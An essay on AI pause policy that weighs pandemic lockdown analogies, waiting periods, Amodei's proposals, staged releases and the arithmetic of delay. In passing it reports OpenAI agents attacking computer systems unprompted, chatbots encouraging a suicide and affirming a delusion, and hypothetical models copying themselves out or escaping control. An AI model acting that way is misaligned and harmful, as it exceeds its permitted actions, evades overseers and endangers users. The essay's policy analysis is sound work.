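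The usual reply is that both countries should pause together. Each would then need enough time to respond if the other secretly restarted, but the time available shrinks as computing power grows. After a 24-month pause, the country that was behind could catch up in under six months. In Gan's example, an agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries do matching, verified safety research. These figures depend on assumed national interests, but they suggest that a pause of several years would need cheap monitoring or limits on new chips.

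Growing computing power also creates a third worry, called an overhang. When a pause ends, developers could use the computers that have accumulated to make sudden and dangerous advances. This could raise or lower the risk. In Gan's first paper, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the lab later moves faster and so spends less time in the most dangerous stages. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. Both results assume that rushing a step to a stronger model doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, a government could keep a speed limit in place after the pause ends.

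Bostrom lists political side effects too. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, and paperwork could crowd out real safety work. If no disaster follows, the people who warned of one could be discredited. He concedes that a failed campaign for a pause might still raise funding for safety research. Announcing in advance which test results would trigger a pause would help with the problem of pausing too early, since officials would have a reason for their timing. It would do little about military exemptions, which governments would have to rule out in the agreement.

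### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. In response, Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Wider access returned later.

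This was a sudden halt followed by a staged release. The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model within days, though many people had doubted that a voluntary pause could do so. The losses from the halt are harder to measure. An estimate could compare the work customers did in those weeks with the work they would have done with the withdrawn models. This would be better than counting Anthropic's lost sales, because many customers could use an older model or a competitor's. Measuring the benefit would require a similar comparison for the attackers or foreign governments that might have misused the withdrawn models.

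To turn such an episode into a rule that responds to evidence, the government would have to state which findings would lead to withdrawal and which would lead to each step of the return. Customers could then plan for a suspension, and outsiders could check whether officials had followed the rule.

### Amodei's waiting period

In a September essay, Amodei called for pacing AI development so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

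In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider policy of pacing. He rejected a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic will wait 14 days and may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If a company produced a stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would add at most 8% to the time between models, a 60-day wait at most a third, and a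 90-day wait at most half. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. This is some evidence that people can use extra time well, though the count does not measure the problems' severity. He called six weeks a substantial delay when leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

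Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI would escape human control after six more generations, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions.

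Other critics see no need to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. Anyone who thinks the risk is already very low can consistently reject a waiting period, because in Bostrom's model launching at once is then usually best. The charge of regulatory capture is about Anthropic's motives, and a rule proposed for selfish reasons could still be useful.

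Häggström's arithmetic fairly measures the time gained, but a short wait could do more if evaluators tested the new model during that time and a bad result extended the wait. If the wait ended after 14 days whatever they found, it would be a fixed delay. Gan studies a similar rule, under which researchers must use models that are many months old to improve AI. Depending on the assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranges from lowering the risk of catastrophe by 36 points to raising it by 12.

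The six-week training delay comes closer to responding to evidence, because Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. But Anthropic will judge that itself, and it has the mixed incentives of the firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. Amodei says embedded evaluators report incidents and check whether a company keeps its commitments, so Anthropic still decides whether to wait longer unless a law gives that decision to somebody else.

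## When a pandemic is a good guide to AI policy

People on both sides of the argument over pausing AI cite the COVID-19 restrictions as a precedent. Some supporters of a pause want an "AI lockdown". They point out that in early 2020 governments kept everyone apart because nobody could tell who had the virus. Tests and contact tracing later let officials isolate far fewer people, which did much less harm. Nobody can yet tell which future AI systems will be dangerous, so these supporters want to halt progress until researchers can. Their argument justifies a halt only while somebody is working on a way to identify the dangerous systems.

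Gary Bauer, a conservative commentator, draws the opposite lesson in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026). He asks whether panic over AI is "this election year's COVID" and accuses Democrats of using both fears for political gain. But Republican governors also issued stay-at-home orders in 2020, and people's motives for warning about a danger do not show how large it is. Bauer himself accepts that COVID-19 was a serious disease and that AI has real dangers. His better argument is that a halt would help China, which he puts six to nine months behind.

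The most widely read comparison concerns jobs. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asks readers to remember February 2020, when people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd, and warns of something "much, much bigger than Covid". The essay reached 75 million views on X, according to Read in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*. Shumer, who runs an AI company, advises people to practise with the best models and build up savings, but does not propose restricting developers. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in an article also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, reply that he invites the kind of panic that was badly calibrated even for a pandemic. Both articles are mainly about how workers should adapt, so they have little bearing on whether a pause would save lives.

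Some policy writers draw lessons from pandemic preparation instead of lockdowns. Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* describes a White House office that advises the president on pandemics, clarifies which agency does what and runs drills. Wasil wants something similar for AI, because US plans at the time covered how to test models but not what to do if one proved dangerous. In *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic*, Bate (2026) says he learned from the pandemic years to distrust governments. He thinks assuming that governance will be benevolent and correct itself is no safer than assuming that a superintelligence will be benevolent.

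### Growth, consent and what waiting brings

AI resembles an epidemic in how fast it grows. One common measure of a model's capability is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* says this length doubles every five to seven months, and calls people's habit of underestimating such growth "exponential blindness". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length more than triples in six months.

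The comparison fails when it moves from growth to harm. In an epidemic, a roughly stable share of infected people die two or three weeks later, so officials can forecast deaths from infections. If infections double every four days and deaths follow three weeks later, daily infections grow nearly fortyfold between the day a person is infected and the day they die. Nobody knows a similar rate linking AI capability to harm. A model that can do tasks three times as long may be no more dangerous than the last one, or it may be the first that can escape its developer's control. An epidemic also runs out of people to infect, as Coogan points out in *AI Is Not Covid*, while AI has much more room to grow. Fast growth is therefore a good reason to start measuring danger early, but it does not show how much danger to expect.

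The comparison holds for people who face a risk they did not choose. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If Coxon is right, these people have a stronger complaint than they would in a pandemic, because a few companies create the risk and a government could restrict them without disrupting most people's daily lives.

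The value of delaying AI depends on facts that nobody has established. Delaying infections was valuable in 2020 because vaccines arrived that December. Researchers knew they were waiting for a vaccine, and they could show that one worked by giving it to some volunteers and not others and counting infections. AI safety researchers can't run such a trial for the problem that worries them most, because a method that controls today's models may fail on a much more capable one.

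They also disagree about how much time safety work needs. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this work takes time even if AI systems do most of it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a six-month halt on its own would be like a lockdown that ended long before the vaccine arrived.

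### Reversing a decision, and paying for it

A government can lift a lockdown in a day, though some of the harm lasts. A developer can withdraw an AI system just as quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026, if the model runs only on the developer's servers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), copies spread cheaply, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes, and no government can recall them all. In this respect, publishing weights is more like letting a virus into a country than reopening a shop.

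Supporters and opponents of a halt disagree about whether it would be reversible. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably end that momentum and leave only the slow improvement of chips. Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely, since people would not forget about something so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*). Grace's argument is convincing for a short halt with a known end, because investors would have a reason to keep their chips and staff. It is weaker for a halt of unknown length, because investors might put their money elsewhere, and rebuilding the industry could take years even if everyone wanted it back.

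Pandemic restrictions and an AI pause also burden different people. The restrictions mostly protected the old, while the young lost schooling and work. A pause could instead benefit the young and harm the old. Suppose safe AI would immediately end all deaths. A 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so a one-year pause improves that person's chance of survival if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year, the cut must exceed about 5 points. Someone who opposed lockdowns because they harmed the young to protect the old therefore has a reason to favour a pause, while someone who supported lockdowns for the sake of the old has a reason to oppose one. If AI would do little for health, most of the losses would fall on developers, investors and customers, and governments could compensate them.

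### Caution without an order, and rivals abroad

Most of the customers who stopped visiting American shops in 2020 did so without being ordered to, because staying at home protected them. People can't protect themselves from advanced AI in the same way. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot is no safer from a superintelligence, and a company that slows down loses sales while everyone else shares the gain in safety. Voluntary caution about AI is therefore likely to be much weaker, so an enforced pause could change behaviour more than a lockdown did.

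In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas markets, regulation and liability all affect AI. This is true of products that need buyers, but a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling anything.

Some companies act cautiously without a government order, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run by six weeks. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) wants a leading company to go further. The company would stop training more capable models, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if no competitor followed. Such a trial would show how far caution spreads between companies. Governments need to know this to estimate what an order would add.

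The comparison with a pandemic fails when the restricted activity can move abroad. Closing restaurants in one country does not speed up the epidemic next door, and may even frighten neighbouring countries into taking care, but halting AI training in one country gives its rivals time to catch up. For Bauer, China being close behind is a reason not to stop. Lifland agrees that the American lead is short but thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

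That plan is consistent, but it depends on an agreement that may be very hard to get. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks reaching one could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful because training needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments can control.

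After a first restriction, public tolerance depends on how that restriction affects people. Willingness to give up rights fell within months in 2020. An expert interviewed in *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026) worries that declining trust could lead people to ignore the next health warning. A halt in AI training would not keep people indoors or close schools, so it might cause less resentment. But Carlsmith warns that badly designed restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

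### Which side has the counted deaths

The largest difference in evidence is that counted deaths are a reason for restriction in a pandemic but a reason for speed with AI. The harms of pandemic restrictions are diffuse or arrive late. About 62 million people die each year, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure, while the catastrophe that supporters of an AI pause fear has not killed anyone. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* objected to an earlier call for a pause because it might delay or prevent medical advances. wolajacy goes further and writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Someone who acts only on measured deaths can therefore consistently support a lockdown and oppose an AI pause.

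The rule seems less neutral when the deaths on record are separated from the forecasts.

| Argument | Deaths on record | What someone must forecast |
|---|---|---|
| For a lockdown | People who died of COVID-19 | How many more would die without the order |
| Against an AI pause | People who die of existing diseases | How many of them AI would save, and when |
| For an AI pause | None from loss of control | The chance of catastrophe, and how much a pause would lower it |

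A death register can show that a woman died of cancer, but it cannot show that an AI system would have saved her if it had arrived a year earlier. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody has observed it curing a disease or destroying humanity. An official who ignores the risk of catastrophe for lack of evidence should ignore the potential cures for the same reason.

Applying the standard to only one side can determine the result. Suppose launching advanced AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction, a year of safety work would remove a fifth of that risk, and safe AI would prevent one death in ten. The table shows the expected number of lives a one-year pause would save.

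| | Count AI's future cures | Ignore AI's future cures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the catastrophe | 76 million | 82 million |
| Ignore the catastrophe | −6 million | 0 |

Ignoring both forecasts is consistent, but it is not an argument for speed, because it still leaves lost income and services to weigh against whatever harm AI already does. Counting both forecasts favours the pause in this example, though with other estimates it would not. *The standard case for delaying AI* criticises supporters of delay for treating the losses of living people as negligible beside the interests of all future generations, but a case for a pause does not have to do that, since this example counts only people now alive.

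People who insist on counting only measured deaths are right that anyone can invent a catastrophe. Bauer points to decades of failed predictions that humanity was about to end, and that record is a reason to distrust confident forecasters. But it is weak evidence that we are safe from extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety. Three such years would be 97% likely if the risk were 1% a year, and 73% likely if it were 10%.

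Waiting for deaths before acting was harmful even in the pandemic. The UK inquiry attributed about 23,000 deaths in England to a week's delay. But other countries could learn from the deaths in Italy while almost everyone was still alive. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so the Irish Times headline *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) applies better to AI than to a virus.

Not everyone with a personal stake in faster cures wants speed. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, a man recalls thinking about the question while his wife was dying. He still believes the balance favours caution, even if people like her cannot benefit.

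### Deaths and near misses already on record

AI has been linked to a small number of deaths of another kind. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. The same month, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusion that she was spying on him.

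Under a rule based on measured deaths, these cases are reasons for restriction. But they support changes to the product, such as better responses to suicidal users, rather than a halt in training, which would leave the same chatbots running. It is also unclear whether these people would have died without the chatbot. So many people use chatbots that some would take their own lives after using one even if it had no effect on them. Researchers could compare suicide rates among similar people with and without access to a chatbot, or before and after a company changed its safeguards.

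Chilson and Frazier give an example on the other side, a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's disease and contact experts. They call this research life-saving. Stories like these cannot show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause, and they are even weaker evidence about the risk from much more capable systems.

Near misses are more relevant to that risk. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, Tabarrok (2026) cites an Anthropic report on five cases in which researchers used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Nobody knows whether the researchers intended to build weapons. Tabarrok also notes that the base rate is unknown, so these five may be most of the cases or a small fraction. His main conclusion does not depend on a comparison with COVID-19. If AI makes a pandemic more likely, preparing for pandemics also protects people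 from AI, and the preparation is useful even if the fears about superintelligence are wrong.

Counting AI near misses is harder than counting infections. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) explains that AI harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, a model might copy part of itself out of a company's systems without being able to improve itself, leaving officials unsure whether an emergency had begun. Governments could agree in advance which incidents to count.

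Policy may change too little before a disaster and too much afterwards. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, observes that lasting international rules usually follow a failure, as nuclear safety agreements followed Chernobyl. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that an AI disaster could trigger a furious backlash and excessive regulation. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would give supporters of restriction a death count to cite, although much of the danger would have existed beforehand.

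### A six-month halt and a staged release

A lesson from the pandemic applies to an AI policy if

1. the policy restricts the people who create the risk, and they or their rivals cannot simply do the same work elsewhere;
2. the extra time produces protection or evidence that officials can check;
3. officials can end or extend the policy before the harm on either side becomes permanent; and
4. officials use the same standard of evidence for the feared catastrophe and the hoped-for cures.

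Supporters of a six-month halt in training usually cite the lesson of acting before the danger is obvious. A halt by American companies alone would fail the first condition, because Chinese developers could keep working. In Gan's example, this would shrink the American lead but might not end it. A joint halt would meet the condition if each country could verify that the other had stopped.

The second condition is the most doubtful, since six months may be too short to learn much. Governments and companies could make the halt more useful by naming in advance the tests and safety methods they want to develop. The third is easier to meet if investors know when the halt will end and what would extend it. To meet the fourth, the halt would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.38 percentage points if safe AI would immediately end all deaths, or by about 0.04 points if it would prevent one in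 ten. The lesson therefore applies to a joint halt with a definite research programme, but not to an American halt in which companies just wait.

A staged release of an AI model is like reopening after a lockdown, when governments let some activities resume and watched infections before allowing more. The comparison works fairly well if the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can limit who uses it, learn from incidents at each step and withdraw it if necessary. Doctors and medical researchers could have access first, which would reduce the number of people who die waiting for cures. Rivals would also gain less than they would from a halt, because the developer could continue training.

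Each step of a staged release would have to last longer than the harm takes to appear. If a company multiplied its users by ten every month and a harm took three months to show, a thousand times as many people would be using the model by the time the first group was visibly affected. A staged release offers no protection against a model that escapes during training or testing, before it has any customers. If the last step is publishing the weights, officials need much stronger evidence for that step than for earlier ones, because they cannot reverse it.
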